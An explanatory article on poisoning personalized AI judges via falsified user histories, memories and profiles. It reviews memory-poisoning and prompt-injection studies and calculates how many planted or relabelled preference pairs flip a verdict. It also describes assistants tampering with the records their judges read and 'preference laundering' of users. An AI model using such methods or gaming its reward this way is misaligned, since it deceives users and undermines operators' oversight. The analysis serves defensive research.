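# Poisoning Personalized AI Judges Through User Histories, Memories and Profiles

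## What is a personalized judge, and what does it know about the user?

In artificial intelligence, a judge is a model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judges because chatbots produce far more text than people could grade. A reward model is a judge that outputs a number, which developers use to train another model or to choose among its answers. Most judges apply the same standard to everyone, but a personalized judge's verdict depends on the user record, which consists of a particular user's past choices between answers, earlier conversations, stored memories, summaries and profile text.

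Judges are personalized because people want different answers to the same question. But a judge that reads a user record can go wrong when the record is false, and someone may have a reason to falsify it. Security researchers use "poisoning" to mean adding or altering data so that a system that later learns from it or reads it behaves as the attacker wants. How much an attacker can achieve depends a good deal on the form in which the judge receives the record. A sentence in a profile, for example, is easy to read and delete, unlike a number in a hidden vector.

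### From scores to a verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a herbal supplement would help with poor sleep, and the chatbot drafts two answers for a judge to choose between. Answer A covers the evidence on both sides, lists side effects and suggests talking to a pharmacist. Answer B recommends one seller's capsules and leaves out the drawbacks.

Reward models usually do this with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), or r(A) and r(B) for short. The probability that a person prefers A is then

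P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In an invented example where A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. The model's prediction is therefore that about 82 people in 100 would prefer A, the balanced answer. Equal scores would give 0.5.

The model learns to score answers from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the one the user preferred. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the preferred answer. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Only the gap between the two scores affects the penalty. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from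 Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as 50 and 0.

A single scoring function works poorly when users disagree. If half of them choose A and half choose B, the best fit is to score the two equally, which matches neither group's preference. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan et al., 2025) shows this effect on a toy dataset called Pets, where half the simulated users prefer answers about dogs and half prefer answers about cats. A shared reward model predicted 44% of choices correctly, no better than chance. Reward models that also saw each user's earlier choices were correct essentially every time.

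The remedy is to add the user information, written z, to the score. It becomes r(x, y | z), the score of answer y to prompt x given z, and the formula otherwise stays as it was:

P(A preferred to B | z) = sigmoid(r(x, A | z) − r(x, B | z)).

Say one user has a long history of choosing answers that cite studies and mention risks. The scores for A and B might become 2.6 and 0.1, which raises the probability for A to 0.92. Another user has always picked short answers that name a product. The scores might become 1.1 and 1.5, which lowers the probability for A to 0.40, so the judge picks B. The two answers are word for word the same in both cases. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the second user may really want a product name. To change the verdict, z has to close a gap of 1.5 points, which it can do even if B's score stays low in absolute terms. Material that raises both scores equally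 has no effect.

### How user information gets in

The most direct method is to paste the user's past preference pairs into the judge's prompt. Before the supplement question, the judge might read five older questions, each with the answer the user chose and the one they rejected, and must infer the pattern. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as widely adopted because it works for a new user without retraining. The paper's own alternative writes the pairs into a small set of per-user weights at the moment of use. The weakness of pasting in old pairs is that they carry a lot of irrelevant detail. When Nam and colleagues trained such a judge on users who cared about cats and dogs, then tested it on users who cared about birds and rabbits, accuracy dropped from 100% to 72.5%.

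A written profile is shorter, and sometimes the user supplies it. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added different kinds of user text to the prompt of OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to predict choices from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and rated the replies. With no user information, o3 was right 62.4% of the time, and even quite a lot of personal information improved this only modestly. Accuracy rose to 63.2% with a self-description, 63.3% with demographic details, and 64.2% with a statement of how the user wanted the AI to behave. The best combination tested, which joined that statement to an inferred persona and the user's own ratings of what matters in an answer, reached 66.2%.

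Users rarely write good profiles, though, so other methods have a model write one. PLUS, a system built by Nam and colleagues, uses two models. A summarizer reads the user's past conversations and writes a short text about what the user values, and a reward model then scores new answers using that text as z. The two are trained together. The summarizer gets more reward when its summary helps the reward model predict the user's actual choice, and the reward model trains on the summaries as they improve. Without this training, a summarizer tends to focus on the wrong preferences. In the Pets data, an untrained summarizer described a user as someone who likes short, factual answers, when the relevant preference was about cats.

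The trained version did much better on simulated users who value either helpfulness or honesty, reaching 69.4% accuracy with the smallest reward model, against 58.1% for a shared model and 59.6% for past pairs in the prompt. On the real people in PRISM the gap was smaller, at 62.9% against 59.8%. The summaries also work outside the system that produced them. Nam and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 acting as judges, with no further training, and accuracy improved by 19.5% and 2.9% respectively. Because a profile is text, it can be moved to another judge, along with any mistakes it contains.

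*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) personalizes a judge without training it. A language model first guesses which of two past answers a user preferred, and explains why. The method discards the explanations behind wrong guesses and keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same user. The model writes a persona from these explanations, and the method then selects the past pairs that are most useful as examples. The judge receives both the persona and the examples. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two anonymous models' answers, this raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge from 56.7% to 62.0%. The gain seems to come from the examples, which also scored 62.0% alone, while the persona alone scored 53.7%, below the judge with no user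 information. The margins of error are about four points either way, so the ranking of the variants is uncertain, but these results give no reason to credit the persona for the gain.

Variational preference learning represents the user with a vector, or list of numbers, instead of text. In the version that Poddar and colleagues designed for language models, an encoder takes labeled pairs from one user, typically two to eight, and combines them into a probability distribution over vectors. The system draws a vector z from that distribution, joins it to a numerical representation of the new answer, and passes both through a small network that outputs the score. One term in the training objective rewards correct predictions, and another keeps the distribution close to a standard bell curve to prevent the encoder from memorizing individual users. On the simulated users who value helpfulness or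 honesty, accuracy with a Llama 2 model was 76.4%, compared with 47.2% for a model shared across users.

Later groups could not get the same benefit. Nam and colleagues measured 58.4% for the vector method against 58.1% for the shared model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that the scoring network can often fit the data from the text of the answers alone, so it learns to ignore z and the system becomes one shared reward model again. They checked by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a user's pairs, which creates a user with exactly opposite tastes. A working encoder produced roughly the mirror image of the original vector, while one that had collapsed in this way produced the same vector as before. A collapsed judge no longer personalizes its scores, so false pairs would presumably have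 little effect on it through z.

Meta Reward Modeling, from Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, stores per-user weights. All users share a few base reward functions, and each user's score is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y).

Suppose φ₁ responds to balance and φ₂ to decisiveness (real base functions need not have such clear meanings). Answer A scores 3.0 on φ₁ and 0.5 on φ₂, and answer B scores 0.5 and 2.5. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A totals 2.5 and B totals 0.9. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B wins by 1.9 to 1.25. Every new user starts with the same weights, which the developers have tuned so that one small correction step on a few preference pairs is enough to personalize them.

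The gains over a non-personal model are small here too. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues report 65.3% accuracy for their personalized judge and 64.4% for the non-personal model, which most of the rival personalized methods they tested did not beat. For the worst-served tenth of users, one version of their judge was right only about 38% of the time. Some of that is bound to be noise, since each person contributed only a few test conversations. But judges already give many wrong verdicts when a user's record is genuine, which will make it harder to tell when a falsified record has caused one.

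z could also come from the long-term memory of a chatbot. A memory entry is a stored statement about a user that a system can retrieve in later sessions. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that extracts short preference notes from recent dialogue, searches them when a new question arrives, and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt of the model that writes the answer. Giving the same notes to a judge would be easy, but that would be a different system, and results from one may not carry over to the other.

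Ryan and colleagues tested a judge with memory. They imitated ChatGPT's memory feature by having a model write one to five insights about the user after each conversation, then gave the judge the whole list, with no retrieval step. On Chatbot Arena, this helped an 8-billion-parameter judge (58.1%, up from 53.7%), made little difference to the 70-billion-parameter judge and slightly hurt the 3-billion-parameter one. On PRISM, the largest judge did not improve. These results show directly that a judge can take memories as input, but they are rather weak evidence that it gains much from them.

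Finally, P-GenRM, a model by Zhang and colleagues, generates criteria from the user's history. For each new question, it reads a sample of the user's past pairs and any preferences the user has stated. It writes a persona suited to the situation, then a rubric (a weighted list of criteria for judging answers), and then scores the answers. For the cautious supplement buyer, the rubric might give 40% of the weight to evidence, 30% to side effects and 30% to brevity. If A scores 8, 9 and 5 out of 10 on these and B scores 2, 1 and 9, the totals are 7.4 and 3.8. The same person might get a different rubric for a question asked while driving, when brevity matters more.

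P-GenRM can also use other people's records to score answers for a user. It groups users by similarity and scores the answers again using the histories of a few near neighbors. It then adds the average score from the user's own history to the average from the neighbors' histories, weighting the two equally. With sixteen passes over the user's own history and eight neighbors, an 8-billion-parameter version reached 75.9% on Chatbot Arena, up from 72.7% for a single pass without neighbors. Using only the neighbors' histories gave 66.9%.

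These differences matter most when something in the record turns out to be false and someone has to find it and take it out.

| Form of z | What the operator stores | Who can read it | Removing one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pairs in the prompt | Old prompts, both answers, labels | Anyone with access to the record | Delete the pair; the next prompt lacks it |
| Profile or summary (PLUS, SynthesizeMe) | A short text; SynthesizeMe adds selected pairs | Anyone who sees the text, including the user | Edit the text, or delete the source and write the summary again |
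| Vector (variational preference learning) | A list of numbers, or the pairs behind it | Nobody, in any useful sense | Delete the pair and recompute the vector |
| Per-user weights (Meta Reward Modeling) | A few numbers; two in the main experiments | The operator, who sees values but not reasons | Delete the pair and adapt again from the shared start |
| Memories | Short notes about the user | Anyone who sees the notes | Delete the note, and any other note that repeats it |
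| Generated criteria (P-GenRM) | Past pairs and stated preferences | Anyone with access; the rubric is readable too | Delete the pair; neighbors' histories stay |

The last column is based on how the methods work, not on experimental results. Nam and colleagues suggest showing users their summaries and letting them edit or remove parts, but did not test this. For every method with a trained component, deleting a false pair from a user's record does not undo its influence on the shared encoder, summarizer or base functions if it was in their training data.

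A readable profile can still be hard to check. Ryan and colleagues compared their personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI. With the largest model, GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of personas a strong match for the right person and 46 to 47% a strong match for a person chosen at random. A user who finds an odd sentence in such a profile has no particular reason to suspect an attack, because profiles that haven't been poisoned also contain odd sentences.

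### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a judge is to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot drafts several answers, the judge scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the judge prefers B, the user reads the advertisement. Producing all the drafts takes time, and Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, consider the method too slow for personalized text. They prefer reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model guides the chatbot's word choices as it writes. At each step, the system takes the most likely next words, adds a multiple of the personalized reward to each word's log-probability, and keeps the word with the highest total.

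Under this scheme, a reward model that ranks answers well does not reliably guide the system to write well. Rezk and colleagues compared how well reward models ranked complete answers with how well the guided system ranked them. On a dataset of summaries, the two orderings agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In another test, the systems wrote titles for research abstracts, and reward models 20 points apart in ranking accuracy led to titles that matched the researchers' own about equally well. Retrieving a user's past examples and putting them in the writing model's prompt worked better than any reward model, at least for models of 3 billion parameters and up. For poisoning, this suggests that the flip rate in a laboratory test is a poor guide to how far guided text would shift or how much worse it would get.

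Developers can also use a judge's scores to train other models. Poddar and colleagues used personalized scores to train simulated robots, for example to put a bowl where a particular user likes it. Zhang and colleagues trained a chat model with 8 billion parameters on P-GenRM's scores and report that it outperformed models with about 70 billion. Rezk and colleagues argue that training a separate model for every user is computationally infeasible at scale. That seems right, but the robot experiments avoid the problem by training one model that takes z as an input and serves every user. Training makes mistakes last longer, because correcting the user record does not undo the changes a bad score has already made to a model's weights.

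The remaining use is evaluation, where a judge stands in for users to assess a company's product. Nam and colleagues had GPT-4o answer prompts for 308 PRISM participants with and without a PLUS summary, and a reward model that saw each participant's survey answers picked the personalized version 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had P-GenRM rank the answers of six language models for users with little history. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary Llama judge of the same size. In this setting, a false profile would change which product looks better, and perhaps which one the company ships, without directly changing any answer.

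All of this evidence comes from research that used public datasets, simulated users and simulated robots. A team at Alibaba developed P-GenRM, and one of the developers of PLUS works at DoorDash, so companies are evidently interested, but this doesn't show that either company uses such a judge to score its customers' conversations. ChatGPT's memory is a real product feature, but it informs the model that writes the answers. The judge with a similar memory was an imitation built for a benchmark. An attack on a chatbot's memory therefore reaches a personalized judge only if the judge reads the same entries, which has to be shown in each case.

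## Who could tamper with a user's history or profile, and why?

Suppose the seller of the herbal capsules wants the judge to prefer answer B, the advertisement, over answer A, the balanced one. The seller could tamper with the answer, with the judge's instructions or weights, or with the user record. People often call all three "attacks on a judge", but they require different access and different remedies.

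### The answer, the judge and the record

An attack on the answer adds text to one of the answers being compared. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) tested this by appending a computer-optimized string to one of two answers and counting how often the judge switched to it. Two judges with 3 billion parameters switched in 31.2% and 32.4% of attempts. Ordinary persuasive text switched them in about 5% of attempts, and random text in 1.2% to 1.5%. This kind of attacker must have an answer in the comparison and must include the string every time.

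An attack on the judge changes its training data, weights or instructions, so it affects everyone the judge serves. For example, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score.

An attack on the user record changes only z, the information about the user, and leaves the answers, instructions and weights alone. As a result, an uncompromised judge applies its usual method to false evidence.

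The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues shows how little researchers have studied this third target. Eight of the 45 studies it reviews attack a judge, using poisoned training data, altered rubrics, instructions hidden in answers, or small changes to characters or wording. None does so through a user record, though one would fit the survey's definition of a judge, which allows for context such as instructions, criteria, examples or "interaction history".

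This doesn't prove that no such study exists, because the survey's search paired "LLM-as-a-Judge" with words such as "security" and "reliability", which would miss most work on assistant memory or preference data. The survey reports one set of experiments in which hostile text in the judge's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) beat hostile text in a submitted answer by 15 percentage points on average. A user record also reaches the judge from the operator's side, so a judge may give it more weight than an answer, but the experiments did not test user records.

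### Who might write false material

| Author | Access needed | Likely goal | Victim | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A page, email or document that the assistant reads | Sell something, spread a claim, steal data | The user | Anyone whose assistant reads it |
| Person with account access | A password, an unlocked device or malware | Deceive or control someone | The account holder | Usually one |
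| Operator of fake accounts | Enough accounts to submit feedback | Promote or demote a product or view | Other users | Anyone served by a model that learns from the feedback |
| The user | Ordinary conversation or settings | Get answers the judge would otherwise mark down | The user, the operator or a third party | One, or many if the scores train a shared model |
| The assistant | Its own replies and, often, the ability to write memories | None needed, if training rewards the behavior | The user, and the operator who relies on the scores | Potentially all its users |

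An outsider needs the least access. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls a document but cannot read or edit the user's memory and takes no part in later conversations. In one example, a marketing page makes an assistant record in memory that the user prefers "Brand X" drinks, which biases later shopping advice. The same template works in many documents, so targeting each additional victim takes little extra effort.

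Account access is harder to get. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls attacks that need the user's credentials or direct access to the memory store impractical. That seems right for an attacker who wants thousands of victims, but not for a controlling partner who has one target and knows the phone's passcode. The partner could rewrite the profile or enter false comparisons, and a filter on web content would catch neither. Studies often leave out such attackers, so there is less evidence about them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) excludes anyone who can act as the user or edit memory directly, as well as shared memory stores.

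A fake account can directly change only its own record, but it can affect other users through anything the system shares between them, such as a common encoder or the neighbors' histories that P-GenRM reads. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also considers hijacked accounts, malware that submits false comparisons and bribed annotators. It caps the number of labels the attacker can flip, because accounts and bribes cost money. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) considers a related attacker, a user with no special privileges who plants memories that affect another user.

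Users can also plant material in their own records. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on a user who mentions an innocent-sounding hobby, role or fictional project and later makes a harmful request that fits it. The assistant retrieves the old memory and treats it as a sign of good intentions. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average, compared with 3.1% without memory. A judge that read the same memory might rate a harmful answer as suitable for this user, but the experiments did not include a judge.

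The assistant is the least obvious source of tampering, although it may write most of the record. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT memories and found that 4.64% followed a direct command from the user, while the system extracted the rest automatically. Some memories cover much more than a user's tastes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) rates ChatGPT memories on a scale from "directly stated" by the user to "unsupported or contradicted". One of its examples is a note that someone relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. A judge that read this note might rate confident medical advice more highly, which could be wrong for that person.

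An assistant can have an incentive to distort the record without intending to deceive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a system trained to maximize a reward may gain more by altering the reward function's input than by doing its task. In its example grid world, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in an observation, so an agent can raise its reward by corrupting the observation instead of collecting diamonds. An assistant that writes the notes its judge will read is in a similar position. If notes like "prefers confident recommendations" raise the scores of its usual answers, training can reinforce writing them.

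*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls this input tampering and distinguishes it from feedback tampering, or influencing the people whose feedback trains the reward model. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes a form of feedback tampering called "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want toward its own objectives. The user's record would then be accurate, so checking it against their current opinions would not reveal the manipulation. Intent is hard to establish in any of these cases. *REALab* (2020), a study of tampering in simulated environments, counts agents as tampering if they corrupt their feedback more than baseline agents do, without trying to separate deliberate from accidental corruption in individual cases.

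There is some evidence of the incentive, though not of assistants falsifying records. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) analyzed the scores of a judge whose job was to predict user satisfaction. Words of caution and plain refusals lowered the score. Referring the user to a professional, as answer A does when it suggests a pharmacist, also lowered it in two environments. But asking the user questions raised the score in the same two environments, so an assistant could also gain reward harmlessly. The paper concludes that the reward permits harmful behavior toward "gameable" users but does not force it.

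Sometimes a user adds an attacker's false claim to their own history. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) includes cases where an attacker plants a claim in a document and the user later pastes the passage into a chat. The system labels the text as coming from the user, who pasted it but didn't write it.

### Why a false record is different

Hostile text in an answer must be present when the judge reads that answer, but a false memory needs only one successful write, as Dash and colleagues point out. The system later retrieves it as trusted knowledge, by which time the page that planted it may be gone. The seller could plant a preference for named products in March and influence how the judge rates answers about sleep in June and back pain in July, without knowing that the user would ask about either.

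A false preference is also hard to recognize. An answer that orders the judge to choose it looks suspicious, but a preference for a product name without a lecture about side effects looks ordinary, because many people have it. Wu and colleagues note that preferences have no ground truth to check them against, so even a human reviewer cannot reliably tell false preferences from unusual ones.

Tampering with the record is less precise than tampering with B, which lets the attacker promote B directly. With the record, the attacker usually has to plant a general preference and hope that it distinguishes between the answers the judge later sees. For example, a planted preference for short answers doesn't help the seller if A and B are equally short.

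### What counts as success

For the supplement question, an attack succeeds if the same judge, given the same question and answers, picks A with the genuine record but B with the tampered one. Take the cautious user from earlier, whose record gave A a score of 2.6, B a score of 0.1 and A a 92% chance of being preferred. If false entries move the scores to 1.8 and 1.2, A's chance falls to 65%, but A still wins and the attack fails. If they move the scores to 1.1 and 1.5, A's chance falls to 40% and the attack succeeds. The smaller shift can still matter when developers use the scores to train a model, because training depends on the size of the scores as well as on which answer wins.

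A fair test also needs a control that adds a harmless entry of the same length as the poisoned one, because that alone would change some verdicts. In Maloyan and colleagues' tests, random text flipped a few verdicts.

A changed verdict does not always change the answer the user receives. If the chatbot wrote eight drafts, B might beat A but lose to another draft. The rest of the system can also block the result. Hossain and colleagues built an assistant that scores candidate answers separately for personal usefulness and safety risk, and its memory cannot change the safety limit. They report that in most of their contamination episodes, poisoning that succeeded in memory still did not produce harmful output. That protection might not stop our advertisement, which a safety filter could easily classify as harmless.

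To be harmed, the user must also believe answer B and act on it, perhaps by taking capsules that interact with a prescription. A simulated user can't do that, so a flip rate from a simulation is weak evidence of how many people would get hurt.

Studies measure attack success at different points along this path, so their percentages should not be used to rank the attacks. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the false entry is in memory, and report an average of 50.46% across two agent systems. Pulipaka and colleagues also measure the whole chain, from planting to later behavior, and report 41.0 to 73.9% in one setting. Maloyan and colleagues report a 31 to 32% success rate at changing verdicts, but they tampered with the answer being judged, and their judge had no user record.

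### When users ask for harmful or one-sided criteria

The attackers discussed so far wanted something the user did not, but it is less clear what counts as an attack when users themselves tell the judge to reward one-sided or harmful answers. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) built a reward model that infers its standard from example preference pairs. When they reversed the labels so that the examples favored more harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy. They present this as evidence that users can steer the model, though a security researcher could report the same number as an attack success rate.

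Gârbacea makes a good case for respecting such choices within limits, arguing that people are entitled to their own values and that forcing the majority's taste on everyone else is itself a kind of manipulation. Someone preparing for a debate may want only the arguments for one side, and a judge that rewarded only balanced answers would serve them badly. The usual proposal is to let users choose within bounds. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) suggests a three-tier policy in which national or international rules and the provider's own rules restrict what users can personalize.

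Users who alter their own profiles to influence a judge can be seen as manipulating it, because the operator may rely on the judge to keep bad answers out. A check is of little use if the person it constrains can rewrite it. *Bait* (2026) takes this view of services that train AI agents with reward functions supplied by customers. It treats a reward function that rates harmful responses highly as an attack, even when the customer supplied it by accident, which makes sense because the resulting model is equally dangerous either way. Cai and colleagues, who develop personalized judges, share the concern. They say that personal rewards should stay within safety constraints, and suggest using a shared safety model to filter the results. They also warn that a reward learned from one person's narrow feedback is easier to exploit.

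The two sides agree on many cases because harm to third parties settles them. The supplement buyer bears most of the risk of getting blunt answers that name a product. But if the buyer wants the judge to reward advice on secretly dosing a relative, the relative hasn't consented. Gârbacea would refuse that request too, since content that harms third parties must stay under universal rules whatever the user prefers. The operator's use of the scores also matters, because one user's preferences can affect other people once the scores train a model they share.

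One-sided answers that mainly affect the user are still disputed. Gârbacea lets users personalize emphasis but not factual accuracy or safety-critical information. Answer B is hard to judge by that rule because every sentence in it could be true, yet it leaves out the side effects. Probably a user may ask for a recommendation without the debate, but a warning about dangerous interactions should stay. Even this compromise assumes that the user really made the request. The operator can reject a criterion that would reward harm to someone else without finding out who wrote it, but when only the user is at risk, the operator has to know whether the preference came from the user or from the company selling the capsules.

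## How far can a false history change a judge's verdict?

Suppose the seller of the capsules has already put false entries into the buyer's record. Whether the judge now picks the advertisement depends on how strongly it responds to that record. The closest measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who falsified users' histories and counted how many verdicts changed. They were testing personalization, not attacks, so they treated a changed verdict as a good result.

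### Reversing the labels

For each test question, the judge first compared two answers using four preference pairs from the user's past. Wang and colleagues then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some or all of those pairs, left every question and answer unchanged, and ran the judge again. They kept an altered history only if it clearly pointed to a user who would want the other answer, and they left out questions that the judge had gotten wrong the first time. The flip rate is the share of the remaining verdicts that changed, which would be 100% for a judge that read the labels perfectly.

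Judges that had the pairs in their prompt changed 14.05% of their verdicts on average. The figure was 77.81% for the paper's own method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT). P-TTT uses the same pairs to update a small set of per-user weights before scoring the new answers.

All the users were simulated. In a dataset called UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other type the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds users who care about truthfulness or about how well an answer follows instructions. In PersonalLLM, each user's taste is a different blend of ten existing reward models. The judges were small, built on either a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters or a Llama model with 1 billion. The table gives the percentage of new questions on which each method picked the answer the user preferred.

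| Base model | Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | No user information | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, 0.5B | Past pairs in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Qwen, 0.5B | Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen, 0.5B | P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama, 1B | No user information | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama, 1B | Past pairs in the prompt | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
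| Llama, 1B | Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 1B | P-TTT | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

P-TTT beat pairs in the prompt by 3.5 to 22.6 points. The judges with the low flip rate had therefore learned very little about their users. On UF-P-2 they were right 52 to 53% of the time, so many of their first verdicts must have been right by luck. Changing the labels will have little effect on a judge that has learned almost nothing from them.

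Adding the pairs to training raised the Qwen model's accuracy on the UF-P-2 training questions from 48% to 97%, but almost none of that gain carried over to new questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the text of the history, such as which questions the user had asked before. An instruction to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the Qwen model's flip rate from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4.

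The steerable reward model that Hong, Tang and Wang built works from example pairs, and reversing the labels changed its verdicts. Wang and colleagues therefore probably go too far in suggesting that the difficulty may be intrinsic to reading preference pairs from a prompt. An operator who puts past pairs in the prompt should not assume that false ones will leave the judge's verdicts unchanged.

### Why every past pair counts

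The arithmetic of P-TTT is simple enough to show how many false pairs an attacker would need. Write M for the margin, r(A) − r(B), so that the balanced answer wins when M is positive. The model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, k, which it reads off inside the network at the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word). For past pair number i, let

dᵢ = k(chosen answer) − k(rejected answer),

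and for the new question let D = k(A) − k(B). The per-user weights form a matrix W. The model multiplies k by W and then takes the product with a fixed vector h to get the score. Each past pair changes the matrix as follows:

change in W = η · v · dᵢᵀ,

where η is the step size and v is a fixed vector that the model derives from h. W itself does not appear on the right-hand side. A pair therefore makes the same change whether it comes first or last, and whatever the other pairs contain, so the changes simply add up. Each answer's score moves by h · (total change in W) · k, and subtracting B's movement from A's gives

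M = M₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ, where cᵢ = η (h · v)(dᵢ · D).

M₀ is the judge's margin without any history, and each c is one past pair's contribution to that margin. The size of a contribution depends on dᵢ · D, which is large when the chosen and rejected answers in the old pair differ in the same way as A and B. If the buyer once chose a balanced answer about knee pain over an advertisement, that pair might add a lot to A's lead, while a choice between two poems might add almost nothing. Swapping a pair's labels turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, so the pair subtracts the same amount from A's lead that it previously added.

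Wang and colleagues prove this for a model with a single updated block (one layer of the network). In their experiments they updated every sixth layer, and a change in an early layer alters the input to later ones, so the sum is an approximation for the judges they tested.

Some invented numbers illustrate the supplement question. Without any history, the judge leans slightly toward the advertisement, with M₀ = −0.2. The buyer's eight genuine pairs each add 0.1, which raises the margin to +0.6 and gives the balanced answer a 65% chance of being preferred. If the seller plants seven pairs worth −0.1 each, the margin falls to −0.1 and the advertisement wins. Six would only produce a tie. If the planted pairs resemble the supplement question more closely and are worth −0.2 each, four are enough to lower the margin to −0.2.

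Changing the labels on existing pairs works as well as planting the stronger pairs. Each relabeled pair subtracts 0.1 from the margin instead of adding 0.1, a change of 0.2, so relabeling four pairs also brings the margin to −0.2 without making the record longer.

The formula also helps explain why P-TTT's flip rate was below 100%. Suppose the judge had favored A by 1.0 before seeing any history. The eight genuine pairs would raise the margin to 1.8, and reversing all eight would lower it to 0.2, so A would still win. False history can overturn a verdict only if the personal part of the score outweighs the shared part.

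A long genuine record offers some protection, but only if the judge reads all of it, so that the attacker has to outweigh the whole record. *EXACT* (2026), a method for personalizing a chatbot's answers, retrieves the past pairs whose questions most resemble the new one. If a judge did the same and read only four pairs, an attacker's four well-matched pairs might displace all the genuine ones. The P-TTT update also doesn't limit how much a single pair can contribute, but a defense could add a limit.

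### Does better personalization make poisoning easier?

P-TTT is both more accurate than putting pairs in the prompt and easier to mislead. To some extent, the two must go together. If someone reverses a whole history, the result is a good description of a different person, and the better a judge is at reading records, the more reliably it will follow that person's preferences instead of the real user's.

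Beyond that, the evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues report flip rates for only two methods. Meta Reward Modeling, which also stores per-user weights, came second on UF-P-2 with about 70% accuracy, and its flip rate would have been a useful third data point. Accuracy and flip rate also don't rise in proportion. On UF-P-4, P-TTT was only about four points more accurate than putting pairs in the prompt, but it was far more responsive to the labels.

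An attacker also seldom controls the whole history. In principle, a judge could follow a consistent record closely and still give little weight to four pairs that contradict the other eight. P-TTT can't, because it adds the pairs together and counts each one in full. Another way of combining them might reduce the influence of the contradictory pairs, perhaps without making the judge much worse for genuine users, but there seem to be no tests of this on a personalized judge. A judge that personalizes well can therefore be misled by a history that is entirely false, but how much of the history must be false depends on how the judge combines the entries.

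Random errors in feedback are a mild test of a judge, because they tend to cancel out in a sum like the one above, while an attacker's entries all push the same way. Developers sometimes offer such tests as reassurance. *T-POP* (2025), for example, reports that its method for learning a user's preferences from feedback during use held up when some of that feedback was wrong. *SAFER* (2025) compared random and targeted errors in an experiment on a shared reward model. Randomly flipping up to 5% of the training labels hardly changed how well the model scored answers, but flipping the same number of carefully selected labels did much more damage to its judgments of safety.

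### Topics, wording and narrower margins

A low flip rate doesn't show that a judge is safe. A judge might ignore the labels but favor answers that resemble whatever is in the history. The seller could then plant pairs in which both answers recommend capsules by name, regardless of which one the user had supposedly chosen. The label-reversal test would miss this because it holds the text of the history fixed. Wang and colleagues suspect their own judges of using this kind of shortcut.

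Chatbots that write answers behave similarly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user whose stored preferences mention a lively home and frequent small reunions, and who then asks about buying something for a moody cat. The memory was irrelevant to the question, but it made some words much more likely to appear that had almost no chance of appearing without it. The effect may not carry over to judges, because they score text that someone else has written, but it would be worth checking.

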